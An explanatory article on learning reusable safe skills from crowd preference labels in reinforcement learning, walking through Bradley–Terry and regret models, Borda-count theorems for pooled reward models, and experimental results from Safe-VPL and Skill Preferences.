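# Learning reusable safe skills from human preferences in reinforcement learning

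## What are skills, preferences and safety in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train agents to play Go, play video games and control robots. In each case, someone first had to define the reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and this number often leaves out things people care about, such as safety.

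One response to this problem is to learn safe skills from human preferences. People compare pairs of behaviours and pick the better one in each. From these choices the agent learns a set of behaviours, called skills, which it can later combine to solve tasks that those people never considered. The hope is that if people regard every skill as safe, they will regard the combinations as safe too.

### An agent that only has to arrive

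An agent driving a car observes a state s at each moment (the car's position and speed, the traffic around it) and picks an action a (steer, accelerate, brake), which takes the car to a new state. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step also yields a reward r(s,a), and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that the same reward counts for more if it comes sooner. This setup is called a Markov decision process; "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

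Suppose a driving agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and 0 for everything else. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use this case to show what a reward can omit, such as safety margins or anything that discourages aggressive driving. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, arriving after 120 steps is worth 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.30, and arriving after 100 steps is worth about 0.37. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore accept a risk of up to 18% of crashing in order to save 20 steps. It does so even when training has worked correctly, because dangerous driving is optimal under the reward the designer chose.

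The designer can add penalties for tailgating, speeding and so on, but has to think of each one in advance and choose its size.

### Skills and the two levels of policy

A skill is a policy that takes an extra input z, written π(a|s,z). This input, the latent variable, is a short vector of numbers (four in Lin and Brown's experiments) that determines which behaviour the policy produces. With one value of z a car might hold its lane at low speed, and with another it might overtake. The variable is called latent because nobody assigns these meanings by hand; they emerge in training. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) describes the full set of such behaviours as a library of policies. Since z can vary continuously, a skill library may be a continuous range of behaviours rather than a list of separate items, all produced by one neural network.

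To use the library on a new task, the agent needs a way to choose among the skills, so it uses a hierarchy of two policies. The high-level policy, π_h(z|s), takes the state and outputs a value of z. The low-level policy, π_l(a|s,z), takes the state and z and outputs the action. In Lin and Brown's method, the low-level policy stays frozen during the new task and only the high-level policy learns. The designer chooses how long each skill runs. Lin and Brown allow a switch at every step, whereas *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) runs each skill for ten actions.

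Reusing skills shortens training because the agent doesn't have to learn the basics again. An agent that already has skills for steering and braking only has to learn when to use them, and if each skill runs for ten actions, an episode of 1,000 steps needs 100 decisions. Over the first 500,000 steps, Lin and Brown's skill-based agents learned considerably faster than agents that trained from scratch through live interaction.

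One set of human judgements can also serve many later tasks, whereas the usual approach needs new judgements for each. If people do have to judge behaviour on a new task, they can compare sequences of skills instead of sequences of single actions. With ten-action skills, each comparison then covers ten times as much behaviour. These benefits depend on the library containing the skills the new task requires, as Lin and Brown acknowledge, so a library of forward driving will not help the car reverse into a parking space.

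### What a preference label records

A preference label consists of two segments of behaviour and a record of which one the annotator judged better. A segment is a short stretch of states and actions, 16 or 64 steps long in Lin and Brown's data. Some datasets also allow ties. The label doesn't record why the annotator chose a segment or how much better the preferred segment was, so a learning algorithm needs a model that relates choices to an underlying scale of value.

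Nearly all work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each segment a utility u and sets the probability that an annotator prefers the first segment to

P(first preferred) = exp(u₁) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂)).

If the utilities are 3 and 1, the annotator picks the better segment with probability 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72), or 88%. Only the difference between the utilities matters, so 103 and 101 would also give 88%. Some versions multiply the utilities by a factor β that represents how reliable the annotator is. With β = 0 the probability is always 50%, and with β = 2 the 88% in the example rises to 98%.

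The agent's designers have the choices and want to infer the utilities from them. To do this, they fit a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each state and action, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The training loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose the first segment and 2.13 if the annotator chose the second. A surprising label therefore changes the reward model much more than an expected one, which is why mislabelled pairs can do real damage.

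### Reward collected, or regret

The formula does not specify what u measures. Commonly, u is the partial return, which is the total reward collected within the segment: u = Σ r(s_t,a_t). In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object that partial return ignores the state the agent is in when the segment ends. They propose using regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones.

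Regret needs two further quantities. V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy would go on to collect from state s. Q*(s,a) is the total if the agent first takes action a and acts optimally from then on. The difference V*(s) − Q*(s,a) is zero for the best action and positive for anything worse, and the regret of a segment is the sum of these differences over its steps. The utility is then the regret with a minus sign. If chance plays no part in the environment, the sum simplifies to

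regret = V*(start) − (reward in the segment + V*(end)).

Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe but drives at the wall, and the clip stops just before the impact. In the other, a crash is already likely at the start, but the car ends up with only a scrape. For illustration, a scrape could carry a penalty of 1 and a crash a penalty of 100.

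- The car heading for the wall has collected a reward of 0 when its clip ends. It began in a state worth 0 and finished in one worth −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100.
- The car that scrapes the wall has collected −1. A scrape was the best it could still achieve, so it began in a state worth −1 and finished in one worth 0, and its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

The Bradley–Terry model gives a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the car about to crash when utility is partial return, but makes it practically certain that the annotator prefers the scrape when utility is based on regret. This difference is serious for safety because the harm from a dangerous action often comes after the clip ends.

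The partial return and regret models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket happens to win. Partial return ranks a segment with a winning ticket above one with a losing ticket, while regret penalises the purchase in both. The models agree in the special case where chance plays no part and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode.

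Knox and colleagues collected preferences from real people in a grid-world task (a simple map of squares) and found that regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. Using regret also led to policies that fitted people's interests better. This is good evidence, but it comes from one small environment without chance events. The regret model requires more of annotators, who must be able to recognise good decisions, and this is less likely in a field they do not know well. Regret is also harder to compute, since V* and Q* depend on the reward function that the algorithm is trying to learn. Wang and colleagues and Hussonnois and colleagues use partial return, while Lin and Brown test both models.

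### Measuring safety and task performance

Testing whether skills are safe requires a definition of "unsafe" that a computer can check. Lin and Brown mark certain state-action pairs as unsafe, such as those in which the agent enters a hazardous area, crosses a wall or exceeds a speed limit. The safety cost is the number of such pairs in an episode. This measure is crude because a step slightly over the speed limit counts the same as a step far over it.

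Raw rewards and costs differ widely between environments, so Lin and Brown convert them into two ratios. Normalised reward compares an agent with a random policy and with an oracle, an agent that has access to the true safety signal:

normalised reward = (R − R_random) / (R_oracle − R_random).

A random policy scores 0 on this scale and the oracle scores 1. Normalised cost is the agent's safety cost divided by that of an agent trained on the task reward alone:

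normalised cost = C / C_task-only.

HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that can run forwards or backwards, illustrates the ratios. Its task reward grows with its speed in the requested direction, and every step above a speed limit is unsafe. The last row of the table shows Safe-VPL, a version of Lin and Brown's skill-based agent.

| Agent | Task reward | Safety cost | Normalised reward | Normalised cost |
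|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −210.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Oracle | 2688.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Task reward only | 5166.3 | 696.3 | 1.85 | 1.000 |
| Skill-based agent | 2581.5 | 2.7 | 0.96 | 0.004 |

The skill-based agent's normalised reward is (2581.5 + 210.2) / (2688.7 + 210.2) = 0.96 and its normalised cost is 2.7 / 696.3 = 0.004. It achieved 96% of the oracle's advantage over random behaviour and avoided nearly all of the speeding, although the new task's reward contained no speed limit. The figures are averages over three training runs. The preference labels came from simulated annotators, which are programs that apply a known reward function in place of a person.

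The ratios in the table are easy to misread. A normalised reward can exceed 1, and the agent trained on the task reward alone reached 1.85 because it ignored the speed limit. A low cost means little without a decent reward, since the random policy hardly ever breaks the limit but also makes no progress. Normalised costs also can't be used to compare danger across environments. In Reach, a navigation task with hazardous areas, the same method had a normalised cost of 0.166, about forty times its figure for HalfCheetah, yet it committed only 0.4 unsafe steps per episode, against 2.7 in HalfCheetah. The ratio is higher in Reach because the task-only agent had a cost of only 2.2 there.

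### The idea from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Wang and colleagues used feedback to extract usable skills from noisy robot recordings. *SAFER* (2022) added a second latent variable that encodes the safety context of a scene. *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, also from 2022, trained skills using a user-supplied definition of safety. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* then used live comparisons to find the regions that skills should reach, and in 2025 Hussonnois and colleagues extended this guidance from the destination to the whole path. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang (2025) used scores from large pretrained models instead of human feedback.

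*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) replaced comparisons with category labels such as "running". Lin and Brown (2026) learned skills from the preferences of a crowd whose members want different things but agree on what is unsafe. *COLLIE* (2026) introduced a way to steer skill discovery with only sparse human labels.

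## Why not add a learned preference reward to the task reward?

If the reward for a new task omits safety but people's past choices reflect it, a designer can fit a reward model to those choices and add its score to the task reward. This method, called reward combination, needs neither skills nor a hierarchy of policies. Lin and Brown argue that it has two weaknesses when the choices come from a crowd. The reward model learns the majority's goals along with the shared view of what is unsafe, and the outcome depends heavily on the weight the designer gives the model. They support this with two theorems and experiments, but the experiments don't meet the theorems' conditions.

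### A personal part and a shared penalty

Lin and Brown assume that each annotator i judges behaviour by a reward with two parts:

r_i(s,a) = r_user,i(s,a) + r_share(s,a).

The personal part, r_user, expresses what this annotator wants the agent to achieve, such as driving to a particular place. The shared part is −K for an unsafe state-action pair and 0 for any other, where K is a large positive number. This is a strict version of a shared safety criterion, since all annotators agree on which pairs are unsafe and give them the same penalty.

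With r_new as the new task's reward, the ideal policy would maximise the total of r_new + r_share, but the learning algorithm never observes r_share. It has only preference labels, which reflect each annotator's two parts added together. Reward combination pools the labels of all annotators, fits a single reward model r̂ and trains the agent on

r′(s,a) = (1 − ω) r_new(s,a) + ω r̂(s,a).

The weight ω ranges from 0, where the agent ignores the preferences, to 1, where it ignores the new task. The method would work well if the personal parts cancelled out in the pooled data and left r̂ close to r_share, but voting theory shows that they don't.

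### One reward model ranks behaviour by Borda count

The Borda count takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the 18th century. Applied to behaviour, it is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given trajectory (the full record of states and actions in an episode) to a randomly chosen trajectory from the same collection. For a finite collection T,

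BC(a) = (1/|T|) Σ_b P(a preferred to b),

where the comparison of a trajectory with itself counts as one half.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a single Bradley–Terry reward model, fitted to pooled labels, ranks alternatives exactly by their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. In terms of the logistic function σ, the Bradley–Terry probability that a beats b is σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)). Where the average training loss is lowest, its slope with respect to every score is zero. For the score of trajectory a, this condition reduces to

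BC(a) = average over b of σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)).

Each trajectory's predicted win rate therefore equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the trajectory with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score.

Suppose the collection contains three drives. Drive A is safe and slow, B is safe and fast, and C is unsafe and fast. The annotators who supply 80% of the data prefer a gentle ride, and the others prefer speed.

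| Drive | Rank for the 80% | Rank for the 20% | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe, slow) | 1 | 2 | (0.5 + 0.8 + 1) / 3 = 0.77 |
| B (safe, fast) | 2 | 1 | (0.5 + 0.2 + 1) / 3 = 0.57 |
| C (unsafe, fast) | 3 | 3 | (0.5 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.17 |

The unsafe drive scores lowest, so pooling preserves the agreement about safety. But A also scores well above B, which is just as safe. If the new task is to arrive quickly, r̂ will reward the agent for driving slowly.

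The proof assumes unlimited labels and a model that can give each trajectory any score. In reinforcement learning, the model scores a trajectory by adding up scores for its individual steps, which rules out some rankings. Halpern and colleagues discuss failures caused by such restrictions. The Borda count is therefore only a guide to what a real reward model will tend to do.

It also shows that pooled comparisons leave out how strongly annotators prefer one behaviour to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a behaviour's Borda count equals its percentile in each annotator's own ranking, averaged over annotators. Once K is large enough to put C last for everyone, a penalty a thousand times larger would produce the same labels, so the designer can't learn from r̂ how much task reward a violation is worth. A better algorithm would not solve this, because no method can always recover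 even the ordering of average utilities from comparisons alone.

Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The learned reward then discourages the chatbot from mentioning the grants, although they matter a great deal to the minority who need them. A reward model could similarly fail to penalise a hazard that only a minority of annotators recognised.

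### When the safety ranking survives

Lin and Brown's first theorem states how large the penalty must be for safety to come through. Let L be the number of steps in a trajectory and max|r_user| the largest personal reward, positive or negative, that any annotator gives for one step. If

K > 2L max|r_user|,

then r̂ ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

The first step of the proof shows that every annotator prefers a safe trajectory to an unsafe one. The personal rewards in a safe trajectory add up to at least −L max|r_user|. An unsafe trajectory includes at least one penalty of K, so its total is at most L max|r_user| − K. The safe trajectory therefore scores higher by at least K − 2L max|r_user|, which is positive.

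The second step is to show that the Borda count reflects this agreement. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats every trajectory that b beats, and it also beats b. So a has the higher Borda count and, by the result above, the higher score.

The second step holds for any unanimous judgement, whether or not it concerns safety. The first requires much more, because personal reward builds up over the whole trajectory while a single violation subtracts the penalty K only once. The required penalty therefore grows with the trajectory's length.

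### When the majority imposes its goal

The second theorem concerns pairs of trajectories on which annotators disagree. For each such pair, count the trajectories that the largest group ranks strictly between the two, and let N be the smallest of these counts. If the group supplies a share p of the data and

p > (|T| − 1) / (N + |T|),

then r̂ ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does. The best trajectory according to r̂ is then the best one for the group's goal, whatever the new task asks for.

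The threshold comes from a worst case. For any disputed pair, in units of 1/|T|, the group's rankings add at least p(N + 1) to its favourite's lead, and the other annotators' rankings subtract at most (1 − p)(|T| − 1). The group wins if the first quantity exceeds the second, and rearranging that inequality gives the threshold.

In the driving example, A and B are the only disputed pair and no drive lies between them, so the threshold is 2/3, which the majority's 80% exceeds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the gap between the Borda counts of A and B is (2p − 1)/3, so any share p above one half puts A first. At 60%, for example, the counts are 0.70 for A and 0.63 for B. A tighter bound in Lin and Brown's appendix, for rankings without ties, gives a threshold of exactly 1/2 here.

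The threshold is hard to reach in a large collection. With 1,000 trajectories and a disputed pair that the majority ranks next to each other, p would have to exceed 0.999. In Lin and Brown's imbalanced experiments, one goal has ten times as much data as each of the others, so it makes up 91% of the data with two goals and 77% with four. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the majority takes over completely in these experiments, though the Borda count still gives reason to expect that the result will be pulled towards the majority.

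Below the threshold, the learned ranking can even contradict the majority. Suppose the designer adds four safe drives at medium speed with jerky braking. The 80% rank them below both A and B, the 20% rank them between B and A, and everyone still puts C last. B now leads A by 0.81 to 0.79, although 80% of the annotators still prefer A. The learned ranking thus depends on which behaviours the designer includes. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can shift a Borda ranking in the same way, and stored robot recordings are likely to contain many near-duplicates.

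The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Suppose that 40% of the annotators want speed and so prefer B. If they are honest, A wins by 0.70 to 0.63. If they falsely rank A below the unsafe drive C, A falls to 0.57 and B wins. Their false rankings also corrupt the safety information in the labels, raising the count for C from 0.17 to 0.30.

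### Choosing the weight

Even if people label honestly, the designer still has to choose ω. Suppose r̂ equals the Borda counts in the table, and the new task gives rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C, because the unsafe route is slightly shorter. The designer wants B, but the agent prefers B to C only if ω is above 0.33, and B to A only if ω is below 0.83. With a balanced crowd, the workable range would be wider, from 0.29 to 1.

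If the designer had chosen a unit that made every task reward ten times larger, the workable weights for the 80/20 crowd would lie between 0.83 and 0.98, so none of the weights that worked before would still work.

Scale was a problem in Lin and Brown's experiments because the learned rewards were often much larger than the task rewards. Unanimous labels may contribute to this because, if nobody ever chooses the unsafe trajectory, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. Lin and Brown penalised large scores during training and then rescaled r̂ to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the stored data. This standardises the scale of r̂ but not that of r_new, so ω = 0.5 still has a different effect in each environment.

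Tuning could solve this if the designer could measure safety on the new task. But a designer who could count unsafe steps could penalise them directly and wouldn't need r̂. People could inspect a few finished agents and pick the best, but they would have to repeat this for every task.

### Six simulated environments

Lin and Brown tested these predictions in six environments adapted from the Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium collections. In each environment, simulated annotators with different goals share one safety rule.

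| Environment | Task | Unsafe | Annotators' goals | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Move a ball to a target | Coming too close to one of six randomly placed hazards | Four corners of the map | Any location |
| Run | Move a ball along a track at a target speed | Crossing a side wall | Speeds 0 and 5 | Any speed from 0 to 5 |
| Circle | Move a ball around a point at a target speed | Crossing a wall | Speeds 0 and 6 | Any speed from 0 to 6 |
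| Ant | Move a four-legged robot in a target direction | Exceeding a speed limit | Four directions at right angles | 40 directions |
| Swimmer | Move a snake-like robot in a target direction | Exceeding a speed limit | Four directions at right angles | 40 directions |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards or backwards | Exceeding a speed limit | Forwards and backwards | Forwards and backwards |

The annotators' goals are mostly at the extremes, and the new tasks cover the range between them. HalfCheetah is the exception because its new tasks repeat the annotators' goals, so it tests whether safety carries over to a reward that omits it, but not to a new goal. In Reach and Run, a safe agent can do nearly as well as an unsafe one, whereas in the other four environments the safety rule limits how much task reward an agent can collect.

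Lin and Brown compare reward combination with the oracle, the agent trained on the task reward alone, and a baseline they call safety-only preference learning. The simulated annotators for this last baseline judge by r_share and ignore personal goals. The baseline fits a reward model to their labels and adds it to the task reward with equal weight. Reward combination at ω = 0.5 uses the same weighting, so comparing the two shows how much it hurts performance to mix personal goals with safety in the labels. Lin and Brown's own skill-based agents, Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL, also learn from the mixed labels.

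In the main experiments, all agents learn the new task from stored data. The oracle uses a different learning algorithm from the task-only and reward-combination agents, which is one reason a safe agent can score above 1.

### The penalty was too small for the theorem

All six environments use a penalty of K = 10. Annotators compare segments of 64 steps, or 16 in Reach. In Run the personal reward can reach 1 per step, so the first theorem would require K > 128, and in Reach it would require K > 32. In the three robot environments the personal reward is the speed in the target direction, which can exceed 1, so the required K would be higher still. Rewards in Run are never negative, so the personal totals of two segments differ by less than 64, but even with this tighter bound K would have to be about 64 to guarantee agreement.

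The shortfall affects the labels. Take two segments from Run:

- In the first, the ball moves at speed 5 throughout and is beyond the wall for one of the 64 steps. An annotator who wants speed 5 gives it 64 − 10 = 54.
- In the second, the ball stands still between the walls. The same annotator gives it 64 × e^(−2.5), or about 5.

This annotator prefers the unsafe segment and would do so until the ball spent six steps beyond the wall. An annotator who wants speed 0 prefers the safe segment. The theorem's condition was supposed to rule out such disagreement.

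The low safety costs in the experiments therefore need another explanation, which may be the size of the penalty. Lin and Brown chose K = 10 because they found that it already gave agents near-zero cost with good task performance, while larger penalties made it harder for agents to explore. In the three ball environments, one unsafe step cancels ten steps of perfect task performance, so an agent that has a safe way to reach the same goal rarely gains by breaking the rule. Violations probably also tend to last several steps, and the penalty applies to each of them. Most labels would then favour safety even though the annotators aren't unanimous.

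Lin and Brown also inspected reward models trained on imbalanced data in Run and HalfCheetah. Safe trajectories scored higher than unsafe ones, and trajectories that suited the majority scored higher than those that suited the minority, as the two theorems describe. In Run, however, the majority wanted speed 0, which gives the agent little reason to go near a wall. A majority that wanted speed 5 would have been a harder test of safety.

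### How reward combination performed

At equal weights, reward combination reached an average normalised reward of 0.82 and a normalised cost of 0.05. The baseline with safety-only labels reached a reward of 1.04 and a cost of 0.01. Reward combination thus removed about 95% of the task-only agent's violations, but lost mainly task performance. Each table cell gives normalised reward and then normalised cost, and the last two columns average over weights from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.

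| Environment | Safety-only labels | Mixed labels, ω = 0.5 | All weights, balanced data | All weights, imbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.98 / 0.024 | 0.83 / 0.101 | 0.88 / 0.299 | 1.04 / 0.434 |
| Run | 0.99 / 0.000 | 1.00 / 0.000 | 0.99 / 0.030 | 0.91 / 0.473 |
| Circle | 1.04 / 0.000 | 1.09 / 0.000 | 0.96 / 0.128 | 0.82 / 0.144 |
| Ant | 0.98 / 0.007 | 0.77 / 0.078 | 0.90 / 0.371 | 0.85 / 0.335 |
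| Swimmer | 1.34 / 0.014 | 0.83 / 0.000 | 1.29 / 0.121 | 0.61 / 0.137 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 / 0.014 | 0.44 / 0.107 | 1.41 / 1.169 | 1.35 / 1.190 |
| Average | 1.04 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.05 | 1.07 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.45 |

In Run and Circle, mixed labels at equal weights did no harm. They did the most harm in HalfCheetah, where the agent earned less than half of the oracle's reward and still took 74 unsafe steps per episode, compared with 9.5 with safety-only labels. The figure of 74 is uncertain, since its standard deviation over three training runs was 57.

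The averages over all weights are much worse, in large part because of HalfCheetah. Its cost of about 1.2 means that, averaged over the weights, adding the preference reward led to more speeding than leaving it out. Without HalfCheetah, the average cost would be 0.19 with balanced data and 0.30 with imbalanced data. The averages also include weights that few designers would choose, such as 1.0, at which the agent ignores the new task. They measure how sensitive the method is to its weight, but the equal-weight results better indicate what a designer would get without tuning.

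Imbalanced data lowered the average reward from 1.07 to 0.93, and most of the drop came from Swimmer. The average cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. This rise doesn't follow from the second theorem, in which imbalance affects goals but not unanimous judgements about safety. About three-quarters of the rise came from Run, where the cost with imbalanced data was 0.473, with a standard deviation of 0.47. When agents could practise the new task through live interaction, imbalance lowered the average reward from 1.15 to 0.83 but barely changed the cost, which went from 0.34 to 0.32. The evidence that a dominant majority distorts the goal is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it makes agents less safe.

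Results for individual tasks show Lin and Brown's dilemma: a small weight ω leads to unsafe behaviour, and a large one leads to poor task performance. With imbalanced data and ω = 0.1, the agents earned high task rewards but broke the safety rule on many tasks. At ω = 0.9, they were safe on every task but did well only on those that resembled the majority's goal.

The live-interaction results at equal weights, 0.82 and 0.04, add little evidence because the raw figures for reward combination exactly match the stored-data figures in four of the six environments, including the standard deviations. This looks like a copying error.

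### Correcting the task reward instead

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to add a learned reward without a trade-off weight of this kind. The method keeps the flawed task reward and learns a correction g, so that the task reward plus g agrees with people's preferences. When the task reward already ranks two trajectories correctly, the training loss keeps g close to zero. When the ranking is wrong, the loss keeps g close to zero on the preferred trajectory, so the correction mostly penalizes the other one.

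In the driving example, adding g to the task reward would work well if the annotators wanted the behaviour that the new task rewards. The task reward already ranks B above A, so g would stay near zero for both and penalise only C. But most of the 80/20 crowd's comparisons of A and B contradict the task reward, so g would learn to penalise fast driving. The method therefore needs labels from people who have the new task in mind, which means judgements can't be collected once and reused. Lin and Brown can reuse them because they leave the learned reward out of the new task and let the agent act only through skills learned from the crowd.

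## How are skills learned from stored preferences?

Stored preferences are labels that people have already given to recorded behaviour. Wang and colleagues used such labels in 2021 to decide which recordings a robot should imitate. Lin and Brown, who focus on safety, use them to infer what different annotators want and to train a range of skills that covers those preferences.

### Filtering the recordings

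Researchers usually extract skills by imitation. They record a robot's behaviour, cut the recordings into short sequences and train a generative model to produce similar sequences. The model is often a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a sequence of actions into a latent variable z, and the decoder reconstructs the actions from z and the starting state. After training, the decoder serves as the low-level policy.

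The model learns to reproduce all recorded actions, good or bad. If half the recordings show a robot arm moving at random, many of the skills it learns will be random movements too. Earlier methods avoided this by using only expert demonstrations, which someone had to select by hand.

Wang and colleagues replace the selection with labels. An annotator looks at a tenth of the recordings and marks each one as preferred or not preferred. These are verdicts on single recordings, unlike the pairwise comparisons that most of the field uses. A classifier learns to predict the verdicts and gives every recording τ, labelled or not, a probability P(τ) that the annotator would prefer it. The autoencoder then maximises the average of

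P(τ) · [log p(a|s,z) + β (log p(z) − log q(z|τ))].

The term log p(a|s,z) measures how well the decoder reconstructs the recorded actions. The β term keeps the encoder's output q(z|τ) close to a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. This objective differs from the usual one only in the factor P(τ), which makes the model learn mostly from recordings that people would prefer.

The factor comes from a more general rule, in which the weight is P(τ)^(1/T) and the temperature T determines how strict the filter is. If the classifier gives purposeful movement a probability of 0.95 and flailing 0.05, purposeful movement counts 19 times as much at T = 1 and 361 times as much at T = 0.5. A stricter filter removes more flailing, but it also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful.

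### The kitchen experiment

Wang and colleagues also use feedback on the new task. The agent tries out its skills, an annotator compares pairs of skill sequences, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns to score each combination of state and skill. The high-level policy learns from these scores. The method has no separate task reward, so every new task needs new comparisons.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The recordings were 601 expert trajectories and 601 random ones. The six new tasks each required one to three steps, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. Simulated annotators gave 120 labels for extracting the skills. They then made between 300 and 1,000 comparisons for most tasks, each time choosing the segment that made more progress.

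| Agent | Recordings | Reward on the new task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Preferences | Expert and random | Learned from comparisons | Matched the oracle on 5 of 6 tasks |
| Skill Preferences without the 120 labels | Expert and random | Learned from comparisons | Solved no task |
| Atomic Preferences (single actions, no skills) | Expert only | Learned from comparisons | Worse on most tasks |
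| Flat Prior (single actions, no skills) | Expert only | True reward | Worse on most tasks |
| SPiRL (skills), the oracle | Expert only | True reward | Reference |

The skills were usable only when learned with the 120 labels. Working with skills also helped, since both agents that worked with single actions did worse even though they had clean recordings. Tripling the number of comparisons on the new task changed little. On five of the six tasks, comparisons worked better than having the annotator only confirm that a step was complete.

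This is strong evidence that a few labels can clean up a noisy dataset, but only weak evidence that they can make the learned skills safe. The classifier only had to distinguish expert movement from random movement, which is much easier than distinguishing safe movement from unsafe movement. It would probably have accepted a skilful but dangerous demonstration. The method also assumes a single standard of what is good. If some annotators preferred fast movements and others slow ones, the classifier would average their labels.

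### Inferring what an annotator wants

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to avoid such averaging. Its reward model takes a latent variable z as an extra input, so it can score the same behaviour differently for different annotators. An encoder infers z from a preference set, a group of labels from one annotator. Unlike ordinary preference learning, the method needs labels grouped by annotator, but it doesn't need to be given the annotator's identity or goals.

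A single reward model pools everyone's preferences, whereas variational preference learning first groups them by type of person. As long as the grouping works, the majority no longer decides the ranking for everyone.

In a simulated maze where annotators wanted the agent to go to different places, a single reward model blended their goals, so the agent ended up in the wrong place. With the latent variable, the agent reached each annotator's goal about as reliably as an oracle that was given the goals. The method also did better than single reward models when a robot had to move objects to the places different users preferred.

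Poddar and colleagues tested preference prediction with language models, using simulated users who chose between pairs of responses. In one test, half the users valued helpfulness and half valued honesty, and only pairs on which they disagreed were included. A small model with a latent variable predicted 75% of the choices, while the same model without one predicted 50%, no better than chance. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%, so the advantage fell from 25 percentage points to 8.

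Poddar and colleagues want to serve individual users. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder infers z from the answers, and the agent acts accordingly. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed. Lin and Brown use the same technique to build a skill library.

### The training objective of Safe-VPL

Safe-VPL starts with preference sets of 16 comparisons each. For each set S, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the four numbers in z, and the algorithm draws a value of z from this distribution. The reward model r(s,a,z) scores every step of the 32 segments, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the totals into a probability for each label y. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

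Σ log P(y|τ¹,τ²,z) − KL(q(z|S) ‖ p(z)).

The sum runs over the comparisons in the set and measures how well the reward model predicts the labels. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the encoder's output with the prior, which penalizes the encoder for every bit of information it puts into z.

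Suppose that all 16 comparisons in a set are between a slow safe drive and a fast safe drive, and half of the crowd prefers each. Without z, the best prediction is 50%, which gives a log loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per label, or 11.1 for the set. If z encodes which speed the annotator prefers, this loss can fall almost to zero.

Revealing it has a price. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a number in z with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds

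½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

to the KL term. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would cost 2.3, so the encoder gains by using z. If the set contained a single comparison, the most it could save would be 0.69, and the same signal wouldn't be worth its price.

This trade-off also suggests why the method might separate safety from personal goals. If all annotators reject unsafe drives, the reward model can predict those labels without information about who gave them. Encoding the shared judgement in z would worsen one side of the trade-off without improving the other, so the reward model should penalise unsafe behaviour for every value of z.

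Lin and Brown also prove that if every annotator ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones, then so does any group of annotators the encoder forms, and, with unlimited data, so does each group's reward model. The proof needs the same large safety penalty as their theorem about a single reward model, but the experiments used a smaller penalty.

### From a reward model to a policy

The reward model only scores behaviour, so Safe-VPL next trains the low-level policy to produce it. This training uses offline reinforcement learning, which relies on recorded steps and needs no new interaction. The algorithm draws z from the prior, scores the recordings with r(s,a,z) and trains the policy π(a|s,z) to maximise this reward. The KL term keeps the encoder's outputs near the prior, so a random draw is likely to be a value for which the reward model has learned sensible scores.

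Offline training can go wrong when the policy picks actions that are missing from the recordings, because nothing in the data corrects a mistaken estimate of their value. Lin and Brown therefore use Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates values only from recorded actions. When estimating a state's value, it favours the better recorded actions by penalising underestimates more than overestimates, three times as much in most of their environments and nine times as much in Reach. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose value is above the state's estimate.

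This last step resembles the filter in Skill Preferences, except that the weight depends on z. The same recorded acceleration can therefore get a large weight for a fast skill and almost none for a slow one.

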